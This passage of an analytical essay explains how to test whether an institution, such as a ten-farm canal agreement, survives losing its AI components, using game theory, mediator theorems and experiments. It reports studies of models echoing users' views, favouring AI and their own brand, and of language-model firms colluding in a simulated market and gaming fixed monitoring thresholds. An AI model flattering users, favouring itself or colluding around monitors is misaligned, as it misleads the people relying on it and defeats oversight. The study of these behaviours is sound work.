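It helps to remove the jobs one at a time and then all together, because two jobs may depend on the same backup. A retired clerk might be able to read the meters if the AI monitor stopped, or hear complaints if the AI judge stopped, but she could hardly do both, and she should not rule on her own readings.

### How much AI to remove

"Without the AI" can mean three things, and a design may survive one and not another.

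*Without this model.* If the supplier retires the model and offers a successor, the farmers still have an AI, but it may behave differently. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. On public policy, three adopted and strengthened whatever view the user arrived with, one pushed its own view, and two mostly declined to give a verdict. The study did not cover water disputes, but the farmers would certainly notice if the new model, acting as their judge, began siding with whoever had written to it.

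The farmers could lose their AI supplier if the firm closes, triples its price or is banned by the government. They can hire another firm if they hold their own records in a format others can read and the rules don't name the old firm.

The full removal test assumes that no comparable AI is available. This could follow from a long network failure, a new law, or a flaw common to all the leading models that makes people stop trusting them. The milder losses are more likely, so an assessor should work through all three and record the most severe one that the design survives. A design that a routine update could break is very fragile. One that would fail only if all AI disappeared depends on AI roughly as a hospital depends on electricity, and people may reasonably accept that if they have a backup, as the hospital has a generator.

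### Ten farms and one canal

Suppose a smaller canal serves ten farms. Each farm gains *b* = 4 a season from the agreement, in thousands of dollars, compared with every farm drawing as much water as it likes. A farm that secretly draws extra water gains *g* = 6 once. The others notice with probability *p*, and if they do, they shut the farm out permanently, which leaves it with nothing from the canal. (A farm with its own well would lose less.) Each farm values a payoff next season at *d* = 0.9 of the same payoff now.

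A farm that always complies gets 4 now, 4 × 0.9 for next season, 4 × 0.81 for the one after, and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. The part that starts next season is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 today, and this is what an expelled farm loses. The farm therefore compares a certain gain of 6 with a probability *p* of losing 36, and complies if 6 is at most 36*p*. In symbols, the agreement holds if

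*g* ≤ *p* · *d* · *b* / (1 − *d*),

which here means that *p* must be at least one-sixth. A farm that plans to steal every season until the others catch it faces exactly the same threshold, so the assessor doesn't have to check that plan separately.

Suppose the draft has an AI system read sensors along the canal and report any extra draw. If the AI goes and nobody takes over, a theft comes to light only by chance, when somebody happens to walk past. The farms could instead take turns to watch the canal at night. That would cost each of them 0.5 a season in lost sleep and diesel, reducing *b* to 3.5. Leaving aside what the sensors cost, the three arrangements compare as follows:

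| Arrangement | *p* | *b* | Expected loss from one theft | Gain from one theft | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads the sensors | 0.9 | 4 | 32.4 | 6 | Yes |
| Nobody watches | 0.1 | 4 | 3.6 | 6 | No |
| Neighbours keep watch | 0.25 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 6 | Yes |

The draft as written fails the removal test, because removing the AI that reads the sensors and changing nothing else leaves the farms in the second row. A draft that also provides for a neighbours' watch passes, at least in theory. The watch catches only a quarter of thefts, far fewer than the sensors do, but expulsion is so severe a penalty that this is enough to deter theft.

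The margin is much smaller with the watch, however. With the sensors, the agreement would survive a drought that raised the gain from a secret draw to 30. With the watch, it breaks down once the gain passes 7.9. It also breaks down if farm owners become slightly less patient, with *d* at 0.87 instead of 0.9, as might happen if several were close to retirement. An assessor should vary these numbers first, since nobody will know any of them exactly.

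False accusations reduce the margin further. The nine remaining farms can share an expelled farm's water, so they have little reason to go easy on a thief, but they also have a reason to believe a weak case against an innocent neighbour. A farm that may be expelled even if it is honest has less to lose by stealing. If the watch gets an innocent farm expelled in 2% of seasons, the expected loss from stealing falls from 7.9 to 6.1, and the agreement barely holds. At 3% it falls to 5.5, and the agreement fails. Unlike sensors, a watcher in the dark leaves no record that everyone can inspect, so requiring two witnesses might help, even though it would let some thieves go.

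### Why anyone would keep watch

The calculation so far assumes that the farms keep watch at night. Chance sightings alone give a *p* of 0.1. Suppose each farm keeping watch adds 0.015. With *b* at 3.5, the agreement needs *p* to be slightly above 0.19, so seven farms keeping watch are enough. A farmer who expects the other nine to keep watch can stay in bed, save 0.5, and see no increase in theft. But all ten can reason this way. If half of them stay in bed, *p* drops to 0.175, and the farms that still keep watch would do better by stealing.

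The duty to keep watch also needs enforcement. This is easy here because a farm saves little by skipping its turn. A fine of more than 1 for each missed turn would deter farms from skipping even if the others noticed only half of the absences. A farm that refused to pay would risk expulsion, and it would lose far more from that than from any fine. The farms can easily notice absences if each watcher has to hand a key or a logbook to the next one.

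It is better still if people catch cheats while looking after their own affairs. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) argued that people who share a resource can govern it themselves, without privatising it or having an outside power impose the rules. In one of her cases, a Turkish fishery, the fishers rotated daily through agreed fishing spots and did the monitoring themselves. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will notice anyone else there.

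The canal could copy this by giving each farm fixed hours to draw water. The farmer next in line wants her turn to start on time, so she is at the gate when her neighbour's turn ends and has reason to complain if he runs over, without being paid to monitor him. Fixed hours waste some water, because a farm may not need its turn on a wet day, and an AI that adjusted the schedule every morning would waste less. But the adjustments would make it harder for a neighbour to tell whether a gate was open at the wrong time, so the design could lose its human monitors without anyone intending it.

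### When the AI is a mediator

A mediator collects private information and tells each participant what to do, but cannot compel them. Participants follow the advice because doing so is good for them as long as the others follow theirs. If the mediator were removed, the farms would lose the advice that coordinated them and might settle on something worse, but they would not start breaking a rule they used to keep, as they might without a monitor.

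Suppose that two farms at the end of the canal decide every dawn, without seeing each other, whether to open their gates halfway or fully. If both open fully, the channel runs dry and neither gets anything useful. The payoffs, with the row farm's first, are:

| | Other farm opens halfway | Other farm opens fully |
|---|---|---|
| Opens halfway | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Opens fully | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken. The total is largest when both farms open halfway, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either farm could get 7 by opening fully instead. In one equilibrium, one farm always opens fully and the other always opens halfway, which is unfair. In another, each farm opens halfway two-thirds of the time, at random. Each then averages 4.67, and one day in nine both open fully and run the channel dry.

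An AI mediator can do better by picking one of three plans each morning, with equal chances: both farms open halfway, the first opens fully and the second halfway, or the reverse. It tells each farm only its own part. A farm told to open fully knows that the other will open halfway, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A farm told to open halfway knows that the other is equally likely to open halfway or fully, so it averages 4 by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5.

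The payoffs come from a slightly larger example that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1974. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) revisits that example and also reviews experiments on whether people obey such a mediator. In one, which used the game of Chicken, participants followed about 75% of the recommendations that were in their interest and 53% of those that were not. A real mediator would therefore probably achieve somewhat less than the theory predicts.

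Without the AI, the two farms may drop from 5 each to 4.67, a loss of 7%, or they may settle into the unfair equilibrium, in which the more stubborn farm gets 7 every day and the other gets 2. An assessor should look for simple substitutes before concluding that the farms need the AI.

The simplest kind of signal is a public one. In *Correlated Equilibrium*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the example of a traffic light, which tells one driver to go and the other to wait. The farms could use a calendar in the same way, with one opening fully on odd dates and the other on even dates. Each would average 4.5, slightly less than when both act at random, but they would never run the channel dry. The AI mediator does better than the calendar because it keeps each farm's instruction secret from the other. If a farm told to open halfway knew that the other had the same instruction, it would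 open fully.

Even keeping a secret doesn't always require an AI. In Aumann's version, a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. One player learns only whether it picked A, and the other learns only whether it picked C. On the canal, a locked drum with two small windows could do this. The first farm would open its gate fully on A and the second would do so on C. Otherwise, each farm would open its gate halfway.

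The two farms can also do without secrets if they meet every day and can see afterwards what the other did. Suppose they agree to always open halfway, for 6 each, and to go back to acting at random after any breach. A farm that breaks the agreement gains 1 today and loses 1.33 on every later day, so it ends up worse off if it values tomorrow's payoff at more than three-sevenths of today's. Neighbours who deal with each other often can therefore do better than they would with Aumann's mediator, as long as each can see whether the other cheated. A mediator is more useful to strangers, or where nobody can tell afterwards who did what.

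### Replacing a mediator with talk

A drum or a calendar can't replace a mediator that has to collect private information. Each of the ten farms may know how dry its own fields are and prefer not to tell the others, who could use the information against it the next time they bargain. An AI can hear from all ten in confidence and tell each when to draw water. The farms could hire a person to do the same, such as an auditor from the nearest town. If they trust nobody, they can sometimes get the same result by talking to each other.

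Kar, Ray and Serrano (2005) observe that correlated equilibrium, the theory behind Aumann's example, relies on a fictitious mediator, and that it would be desirable for the players to communicate among themselves instead. Game theorists call such communication cheap talk, because the messages don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding. Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that four or more players can replace a mediator with cheap talk if none of them has private information. Combined with a general method that Françoise Forges published in 1990, his result also covers players who have private information. Both the result and the method assume that players might cheat one at a time, but not in groups.

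The farms can use curves to calculate with everyone's secrets without anyone hearing them. To share a secret number so that no three farms could work it out together, a farm picks a random cubic curve whose height at zero is the secret, and privately gives each of the ten farms the height at a different point. Four points determine a cubic curve, but three reveal nothing about its height at zero. If every farm shares its water needs this way, each can add up the heights it has received. The sums lie on a new curve whose height at zero is the total need, so the farms can work out the total while each farm's own figure stays secret. More complicated calculations take more steps, but the farms can organise them so that each learns only its own recommendation.

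Suppose three of the ten farms lie about their heights. The true curve still passes through the seven honest points. Any other cubic curve can pass through at most six points, the three false ones and three of the honest ones, so the farms can tell which curve is right. With nine farms, the true curve and a false one could each pass through six points, and the farms could not tell which was right. To be safe, a group therefore needs more than three times as many members as it has potential cheats.

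The exact conditions come from a 2006 paper by Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern and its sequel, *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007). The number of players is *n*. Up to *k* players may deviate together for their own gain, and up to *t* more, whose goals are unknown, may do anything at all. The last column of this table shows the conditions for the ten farms, assuming that one is unpredictable (*t* = 1).

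| Players needed | What else the players need | Largest scheming group that ten farms could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | Nothing beyond private messages | 2 |
| *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | Knowledge of each other's payoffs, and a punishment they can all fall back on | 3 |
| *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | A way to announce something to everyone at once | 3 |
| *n* > *k* + 3*t* | Cryptography | 6 |
| *n* > *k* + *t* | Cryptography, and a trusted system for verifying who sent what | 8 |

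In the last three rows, talk replaces the mediator only approximately, so a cheat might still gain a little, though the players can make that gain as small as they like. Below each threshold, talk can't replace the mediator in at least one game, but it may still work in others. The two farms playing Chicken are too few for the methods in the first three rows, but they could replace the mediator approximately by using cryptography.

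Small groups also have a problem with how the talk ends. The economist Elchanan Ben-Porath had proposed a method for three players that always finished within a fixed number of rounds, but Abraham and colleagues proved that no such method can work in general. If the talk has to finish by a known round, at some point one player can know the answer before another does, and can gain by no longer cooperating. The players have to leave the number of rounds to chance, so that nobody knows when it is safe to stop.

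These theorems show that a trusted mediator is often unnecessary in principle. They assume several things that real politics lacks:

- *Cheats are few.* In the basic case they must be fewer than a third of the players. Political parties and blocs of upstream farms are often larger than that.
- *Messages arrive on time.* Where they can be delayed, *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) proves that talk can fail unless *n* exceeds 4*k* + 4*t*. The ten farms could then no longer be sure of coping with three cheats. Politicians delay messages on purpose.
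- *Nobody can intercept or forge messages.* Abraham and colleagues accept that their results move trust from the mediator to the communication system, though they think people may find such a system easier to trust.
- *Everyone agrees about the odds.* Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, assumes players who start from the same beliefs about how likely things are. Opposing parties seldom do.
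- *The mediator knows only what the players tell it.* An AI that also studies satellite pictures of the snow in the mountains has information that the farms can't recreate by talking.

The methods also take a great deal of arithmetic, so the farms would need ordinary software. The software counts as plain equipment and may stay in place during the removal test, but someone has to maintain it. Talk can replace only the mediator, so the farms would still need another way to catch thieves and lock gates. For most institutions, an assessor will do better to look for a calendar, a clerk or an outside auditor, and to keep the theorems for cases where the secrets matter and the members trust no one.

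### Asking for a design that needs no AI

An AI that drafts an institution influences how many of these jobs go to AI. Its supplier earns more from a scheme that needs a model every season than from one that needs it once. Even without that motive, training may have biased the model toward AI solutions, and several recent studies suggest that models have this bias.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers and start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. This may be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The prompts also asked for the best options "right now", which favours whatever is in fashion.

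Their comparison with official salary records is harder to dismiss. The models overestimated pay by 11% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more. All eleven models erred in the same direction, so consulting a model from another supplier would not have corrected the mistake.

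Models can also favour their own brand. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which model they were, sometimes falsely, and asked them to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave higher ratings to whatever was linked to the name they were given. The differences were small, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and both models are now old. But telling them to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference, so a farmer who adds "be objective" to her request shouldn't expect it to help much.

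The evidence is mixed. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), eight models rated their trust in human experts and in algorithms on a 100-point scale. Every model rated the humans higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet on one. The models bet on the algorithm too often, even when its record was clearly worse. The main results date from mid-2024, and newer models may differ. Still, a model's stated respect for human judgment is weak evidence of what it will recommend.

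None of these studies asked a model to design an institution, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same tendency would appear in such designs. Guarding against it takes so little effort that an assessor needn't wait for proof.

The farmers' best protection is to ask the AI for the best design that uses no AI after adoption, rather than asking whether the canal needs AI monitoring. They should ask in a fresh conversation, with the same budget and facts as for the original draft. Pradhan and colleagues found that when users asked six models for help with a question, the models' own positions often influenced the replies, and 85% of the replies that criticised the user's view did not disclose that the model had a view of its own. But when the researchers told the same models which side to argue, all six argued it at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own position. Designing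 a canal scheme is a different task, but a model that can argue an assigned side without holding back has a good chance of doing the same with an assigned design.

People should then compare the two designs, because a model would be a poor judge between its own scheme and one the farmers wrote. *AI-AI Bias* (Walter Laurito and others, 2024) reports that language models favour text written by language models, and *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines a similar bias in recruitment.

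The farmers should also measure the important numbers themselves. If the model that drafted the scheme guesses that a neighbours' watch would catch 15% of thefts, the design without AI appears to fail, but it would work if the true figure is 25%. The farmers can estimate the true figure by staging a few dozen secret draws and counting how many the watch notices.

The sensors save each farm the 0.5 a season that the watch would cost, or 5 for all ten farms, so the farmers should pay at most 5 a season for them, and less if they might lose the AI. Suppose the sensors are free, the farms let the watch lapse, and losing the AI would end the agreement for good. The sensors are then a worse choice than the watch if the chance of losing the AI is more than about 1.6% a season. If the farms could instead restart the watch after one lost season, the sensors would be the better choice up to a chance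 of about 16%.

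## Trying the rules on people with the AI switched off

The calculations for the canal assume that farmers weigh gains against losses according to the formula. Real farmers may steal out of spite, or stay honest when they would gain by stealing. So a design that works on paper still needs a trial in which people live under the rules for a while, either in a game for real money or in a pilot scheme, and somebody switches the AI off.

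A trial needs rules that still exist once the AI is off. An AI that decides each morning how much water each farmer gets may leave no such rules. Its policy, the way it turns observations into actions, is often a neural network, which is a mathematical function with thousands of numbers set by training. Nobody can read a rule off those numbers, so a trial without the network would only show how farmers behave without rules.

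Before recruiting anyone, the assessor should therefore try to restate the policy as a rule that people can understand and apply. They understand it if they can predict what they would get by cheating. They can apply it if they have the information it needs and can work out the result themselves, as with a printed quota formula.

A rule that people can read may still be hard for them to run. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, had a language model write and revise short computer programs that decide which of ten simulated players hears about which discovery. The best program raised the number of discoveries by 37% over standard arrangements, such as fixed networks of contacts. Anyone who knows the programming language can read these programs. But the programs check what every player knows at every step, and a real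 research group has no record of that. Because the players were simulated, the result also doesn't show that people would follow the program.

### Sharing a field of flowers

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, replaced a trained network with a simple rule and tried both on people. In their game, four players meet online, play for money and share a pool of 200 units, which the instructions call flowers in a field. Each round, a "manager" divides the flowers among the players. Each player keeps some as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40% and goes back into the field. The field never holds more than 200 flowers, and if it empties, it stays empty. In the first three experiments the game lasted 40 rounds, but the players did not know this.

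The players can keep the field full forever if each returns five-sevenths of what they receive, because 5/7 × 1.4 = 1. With a full field and equal shares, each player gets 50, keeps 14.3 and returns 35.7. A player who keeps all 50 gains an extra 35.7 immediately, and what happens next depends on how the manager shares out the flowers.

If the field holds *R* flowers, and a player returned *c* of the total *C* that came back in the last round, that player receives

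*w* · *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) · *R* · *c*/*C*,

where *w* is a sharing weight between 0 and 1. Koster and colleagues began with three fixed weights:

- *Equal sharing* (*w* = 1) gives everyone a quarter of the field, whatever they did before. If the other three go on returning five-sevenths, a player who returns nothing collects 50, then 37.5, then 28.1, and eventually 200 in total. An honest player needs fourteen rounds to earn as much.
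- *Proportional sharing* (*w* = 0) gives a player who returned nothing no flowers at all. That player then has nothing to return, and so is out for good.
- *Mixed sharing* (*w* = 0.5) splits the difference.

To find a better manager, the researchers recorded 537 games played by people and trained neural networks to imitate the players. These virtual players could play millions of games. The researchers then trained another network to be the manager by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, in this case the total that the virtual players kept over the whole game. Finally, they tested the trained manager and the three fixed formulas on new people, with 40 groups under each.

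| Manager | Games in which the field lasted 40 rounds | Players still taking part in those games |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 5% | All four |
| Mixed sharing | 30% | All four |
| Proportional sharing | 60% | Never all four |
| Trained network | 65% | All four in 55% of them |

Players under the network kept about 150% more in total than players under proportional sharing, the best of the fixed formulas. They also ended up more equal, with a Gini index just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under proportional sharing. The index is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

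The network shared more equally when the field was full. When flowers were scarce, it cut off players who had returned little, usually for one to five rounds, which equal sharing never does. Unlike proportional sharing, it then brought them back with a generous offer.

### One line of arithmetic in place of the network

Koster and colleagues then looked for a formula that would do roughly what the network did. They let the sharing weight depend on how full the field was, as *w* = (*R*/200)^*k*, tried many values of *k* on the virtual players, and chose the one that earned the players most, *k* = 22. With such a high power, the manager shares equally only when the field is nearly full. The last two columns of this table show what the rule gives the players if one of them returned nothing in the last round and the other three returned equal amounts:

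| Flowers in the field | *w* | Player who returned nothing | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Suppose the field is full, three players return five-sevenths of their flowers, and the fourth keeps all 50. The field drops to 150, and the fourth player gets almost nothing in the next round. If the other three now return 80% of what they receive, the field recovers to 168 and then to 187. The fourth player gets less than one flower in the second round after the offence and about 11 in the third. If all four then return 80%, the field is full again and everyone gets 50. Under this rule, the fourth player loses flowers for the offence and later regains a full share, much as they would have under the network, and nobody has to judge the case.

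But the forgiveness depends on the others being generous. If they return only five-sevenths, the field stays at 150 and the fourth player stays out. That player gained 35.7 by cheating but now loses 14.3 a round, which erases the gain within three rounds.

A clerk with a calculator could run this rule. Three further experiments tested it, the network, or both:

| Experiment | Groups per manager | Total kept by the players | Equality | Players' preference |
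|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 40 | No significant difference between the rule and the network; both beat proportional sharing | Rule more equal | Rule |
| Third, with a retrained network | 80 | Network higher | Rule more equal | Rule |
| Fourth, with three games in a row | 40 | Network beat proportional sharing; rule not tried | Rule not tried | Not asked |

Replacing the network with one line of arithmetic therefore cost the players little or nothing in total, and made them more equal. Players also rated the rule as fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers explained how the rule worked but told players only the network's goal, which was for everyone to make as much money as possible. Some players may have just liked knowing what the manager would do. But that is partly an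 advantage of the rule, since nobody could have explained the network as clearly.

Under the network, players kept more in the third game than in the first, while under proportional sharing they kept less. The fourth experiment doesn't show whether groups would also improve with practice under the simple rule, and practice matters for an institution that has to last for years.

The experiments also removed much less than the removal test does. They took away the network that worked out the shares but kept a manager that controlled every flower. No player could pick flowers at night, bribe the manager or overthrow it, so in Hurwicz's terms the players had only legal moves. Koster and colleagues designed it this way to learn what an allocator could achieve when players can't talk, vote or punish one another. For the canal, their result supports using a printed formula for the quotas, but it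 doesn't show who would close the gate on a thief, or why that person would follow the formula.

The sessions were also short, at 15 to 35 minutes, and the players were strangers from Britain and the United States. An assessor could easily make the game harder by giving the manager's job to one of the players, who could then steal, or by letting everyone pick their own flowers and vote on whom to shut out. If the field still lasted, that would be evidence that the rule enforces itself.

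### Two earlier designs without their networks

DeepMind researchers had already trained a network to design rules that people would vote for. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues gave four players incomes that were often unequal and let them pay into a fund that grew by 60%. The network divided the proceeds. Players tried the network's scheme and a rival, then voted on which to play again. The network's scheme won 66% of the votes against equal division and 61% against returning each player's own contribution with its growth. It won 54.5% against its closest rival, which paid players according to the share of their own income they contributed.

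If the network were switched off, players could still consult a chart of its policy. The network had no memory of earlier rounds, so a two-dimensional chart can show how its division of the fund depends on what the richer player and the poorer players put in. Roughly, it pays people according to the share of their income that they contribute, and gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The researchers did not test a written version of this policy, but they did test human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them for each vote they won. New players still preferred the network, by 62% to 38%, and the referees responded less than the network did to what people had contributed. If an AI allocator disappears, a written rule may therefore be a safer replacement than a well-meaning person who can divide the fund however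 they like.

The votes show which scheme people liked, but they are weak evidence of whether people would obey it if they could cheat. Koster and colleagues also said that their results do not support "AI government", and that elected officials should keep control of how policies are carried out.

*The AI Economist* (2020) describes a network built at the software company Salesforce to set income tax in a simulated economy. Four simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, and the network can change the tax rates ten times per game. The researchers scored each tax system by multiplying equality by total income. In the simulation, the network's tax system scored 16% higher than the next best, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

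For the trial with people, the researchers replaced the live network with a single fixed tax schedule from their simulations, nicknamed "Camelback" for its shape. They lowered the income brackets to a third of their original values because people earned less than the simulated workers. Groups of four then played five-minute games under this schedule, without trade. It scored about as well as Saez's formula and significantly better than no tax at all. It also beat every alternative on another measure that gives more weight to the poorest players.

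Without the network, any tax office could still use the printed table of tax rates, but it would have to find out what people earned. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, the journal version of the work, point out that their simulated workers cannot hide income. The workers did learn to pay less tax lawfully, by earning a lot in one period and little in the next, and the network still did well. But neither the simulation nor the game allowed evasion, which is the most serious breach for a real tax law.

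### Societies made of language models

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to simulate societies with language models instead. In *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*, for example, Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026) vary the institutions of a simulated society and compare the results with political and economic theory.

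Srinivasan and Patapati (2025), in *Democracy-in-Silico*, built a small state out of 17 language-model agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister. Each agent had a life story with traumas and hidden aims. Over ten legislative sessions, the state faced a budget crisis and then a water shortage. A program scanned what the agents said and wrote for signs that they were trying to hold on to power, such as a call to ban the opposition from a debate. It turned these signs into an index on which a lower score is better.

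| Charter | Debate | Power-preservation index | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Free | 1.85 | 2 |
| Principles, such as minority participation | Free | 0.92 | 6 |
| Principles, such as minority participation | Led by an AI mediator | 0.45 | 9 |

The last two rows show what the mediator adds. The best design relies on AI support, and without the mediator its index is twice as high, though still half that of the state with the minimal charter. However, the agents in the middle row never had a mediator, so the comparison can't show what happens when an assembly loses one it has grown used to. The index also measures talk rather than action, and the researchers ran each design only a few times. They also wrote the charter's principles into the instructions of the agents who governed, an advantage that no constitution has with human legislators.

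The sharpest contrast between writing a rule down and enforcing it comes from a simulated market. In Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, two firms run by language models repeatedly choose how much to make of two products, and the price of each product falls as output rises. Economists call this a Cournot market. The firms can collude without exchanging a word if each leaves one product to the other. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions:

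| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50% |
| A written ban on collusion in each firm's instructions | 44.4% |
| Rules with warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it. Under the enforced rules, a program monitored output and market shares. When these crossed fixed thresholds, it first warned the firm, then fined it 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally suspended it for several rounds. These penalties deter in the same way as expulsion from the canal.

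The program that detects collusion contains no language model, so it could stay in place during the removal test, as a water meter could. But it had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. Because the firms kept testing the rules, the rules would probably not have held for long if whoever ran the program had stopped, though nobody tried this. The program also punished firms for the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, which were concentrated and specialised production. Firms that found another way to collude would have escaped both the fines and the researchers' measure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that fixed thresholds can invite such gaming.

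### Why these results may not carry over to people

Different language models behave differently under the same rules. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) tested seven populations of agents, each built on a different model, under the same five rules in 228 situations, and compared them with a simulation of cooperative players. With the main model, Gemini 3 Pro, the results differed from the simulation under all five rules, and they also varied from model to model. At most one of these populations can match what people would do, and nobody can tell which, if any, without testing the rules on people.

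Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns researchers against assuming that AI populations behave like human ones. He worries that principles from human institutions may fail for AI agents, which can be copied or replaced and so have less reason to protect a reputation. The same differences make it risky to draw conclusions about people from AI agents. The written ban in the Cournot market may have failed because the firms had nothing to lose by ignoring it, whereas a human manager who ignores a ban on cartels may lose a career and feel ashamed.

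The older experiments give direct evidence of such differences. In the AI Economist trial, people blocked each other's way to wood and stone and trapped each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. For Democratic AI, the researchers trained a second network on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When people compared the two networks, 57% preferred the one trained on imitations of real players. The second network had paid the poorer majority so generously that the richest player stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off.

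Imitations of real players do better. The virtual players in the flowers game closely predicted the results with people, even for the simple rule, which they had not been trained on. But removing the AI from such a simulation may not replace the human trial. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, explains that models trained by imitation miss the moments when a group moves from one equilibrium to another. For instance, few people buy a telephone while few others have one, and then suddenly almost everybody does. Removing an AI may cause such a jump, from a state where everyone expects obedience to one where nobody does, and virtual players trained only on games with a working manager have no data on what happens next.

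Simulations are still useful for finding loopholes. If language models playing farmers bribe the clerk, the designer can fix the rules before paying people to play. Tacchetti and colleagues say the field is largely at the proof-of-concept stage, and they warn that people may deliberately disrupt or exploit a mechanism that worked well in training.

### Switching the AI off in half the groups

None of these studies took an AI away from people living under its rules to see whether they would keep following those rules. Researchers could easily adapt the flowers game to test this. All groups would start with the AI and play until their behaviour settled. Researchers would then remove the AI from half the groups, chosen at random. They would need to randomise whole groups rather than individual players, because players in the same group affect each other.

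The organisers should not warn players that the AI will be switched off, but they have to tell them once it has been. Players who know that the AI will leave after round 40 may strip the field in round 39, and the trial would then measure their response to the deadline. Players who are not told that the AI has gone may keep obeying because they think it is still watching. The other groups should get a message of similar length at the same moment, saying that the AI will continue, so that the interruption itself cannot explain any difference between groups. The organisers can tell everyone in the consent form that the management of the game may change.

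*The trial should include only what the draft provides.* If the draft names a human panel or a printed formula as a backup, participants use that in place of the AI. The organisers must not help, because an experimenter who settles a quarrel is doing the AI's job.

Players need to be able to cheat by making the illegal moves on the assessor's list, such as taking flowers without permission, paying the clerk to lie or refusing a fine. If the software makes theft impossible, the trial can't show whether anyone would steal.

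The trial should run long enough for failures to appear. A group can hold together out of habit for a while, and in some experiments skill or cooperation fell only after help had gone (see the later discussion of dependence). Simulations of the flowers game with virtual players predicted that the field would last 105 rounds on average under proportional sharing, so a 40-round trial would end before many of the failures. It helps to simulate the design without the AI first, then run the trial for considerably longer than the simulated groups take to fail. The game should also end at a random round, as in the fourth experiment, where each round after the 25th had a 20% chance of being the last. On a real canal, the trial should include at least one dry summer, when people gain most from stealing water.

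The trial needs enough groups to detect a fall in the share that keep the field going. In the first flowers experiment, that share was 65% under the network. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the AI makes no difference, the assessor needs about 96 groups in each half of the trial, or 192 groups and 768 people in total. At the £15 an hour that Koster and colleagues paid on average, half-hour sessions would cost less than £6,000, and longer ones proportionately more. With only 40 groups in each half, the assessor would miss a fall of this size more often than not. Detecting a fall half as large, from 65% to 55%, would take about 376 groups in each half.

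The assessor should decide before the trial how large a fall in cooperation would be acceptable, because someone who has paid for a design will be tempted to call any result a success. The design should pass only if the trial rules out a larger fall. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since a very small trial will hardly ever find one. Suppose the limit is 20 percentage points, and 62 of the 96 groups that kept the AI are still cooperating at the end. The design then passes if at least 56 of the 96 groups without the AI are also cooperating, because the 95% confidence interval for the fall then stays just under 20 points. The assessor should also set a minimum for the groups without the AI, such as half of them cooperating. Otherwise a design that fails almost everywhere, with or without the AI, could pass.

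*Groups that break up.* Koster and colleagues left out games in which a player dropped out, about 10% of the total. That is reasonable when people lose their internet connection, but in a removal trial some players may leave because the game has become unpleasant without the AI. Leaving out their groups would make the design look better than it is. The safest course is to count such groups as failures and to report the results with and without them.

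A canal with ten farms can't supply 192 groups. The farmers could play the game themselves first, and then turn the AI off on the real canal for one season. Sealed meters, which nobody could use to accuse a neighbour, would show afterwards whether more water had gone missing than in the season before. One season is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because it may have been a wet year. A country can't test its constitution even this way, because the most important rules may face a serious challenge only once in a generation.

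## Comparing the design with the record of national constitutions

A country can't test a draft constitution in a real coup or military defeat, but other countries' constitutions have been through hundreds of such crises. An assessor can start with the base rate, meaning how often similar constitutions survived, before asking what is special about the draft.

### What counts as a constitution, and as its death

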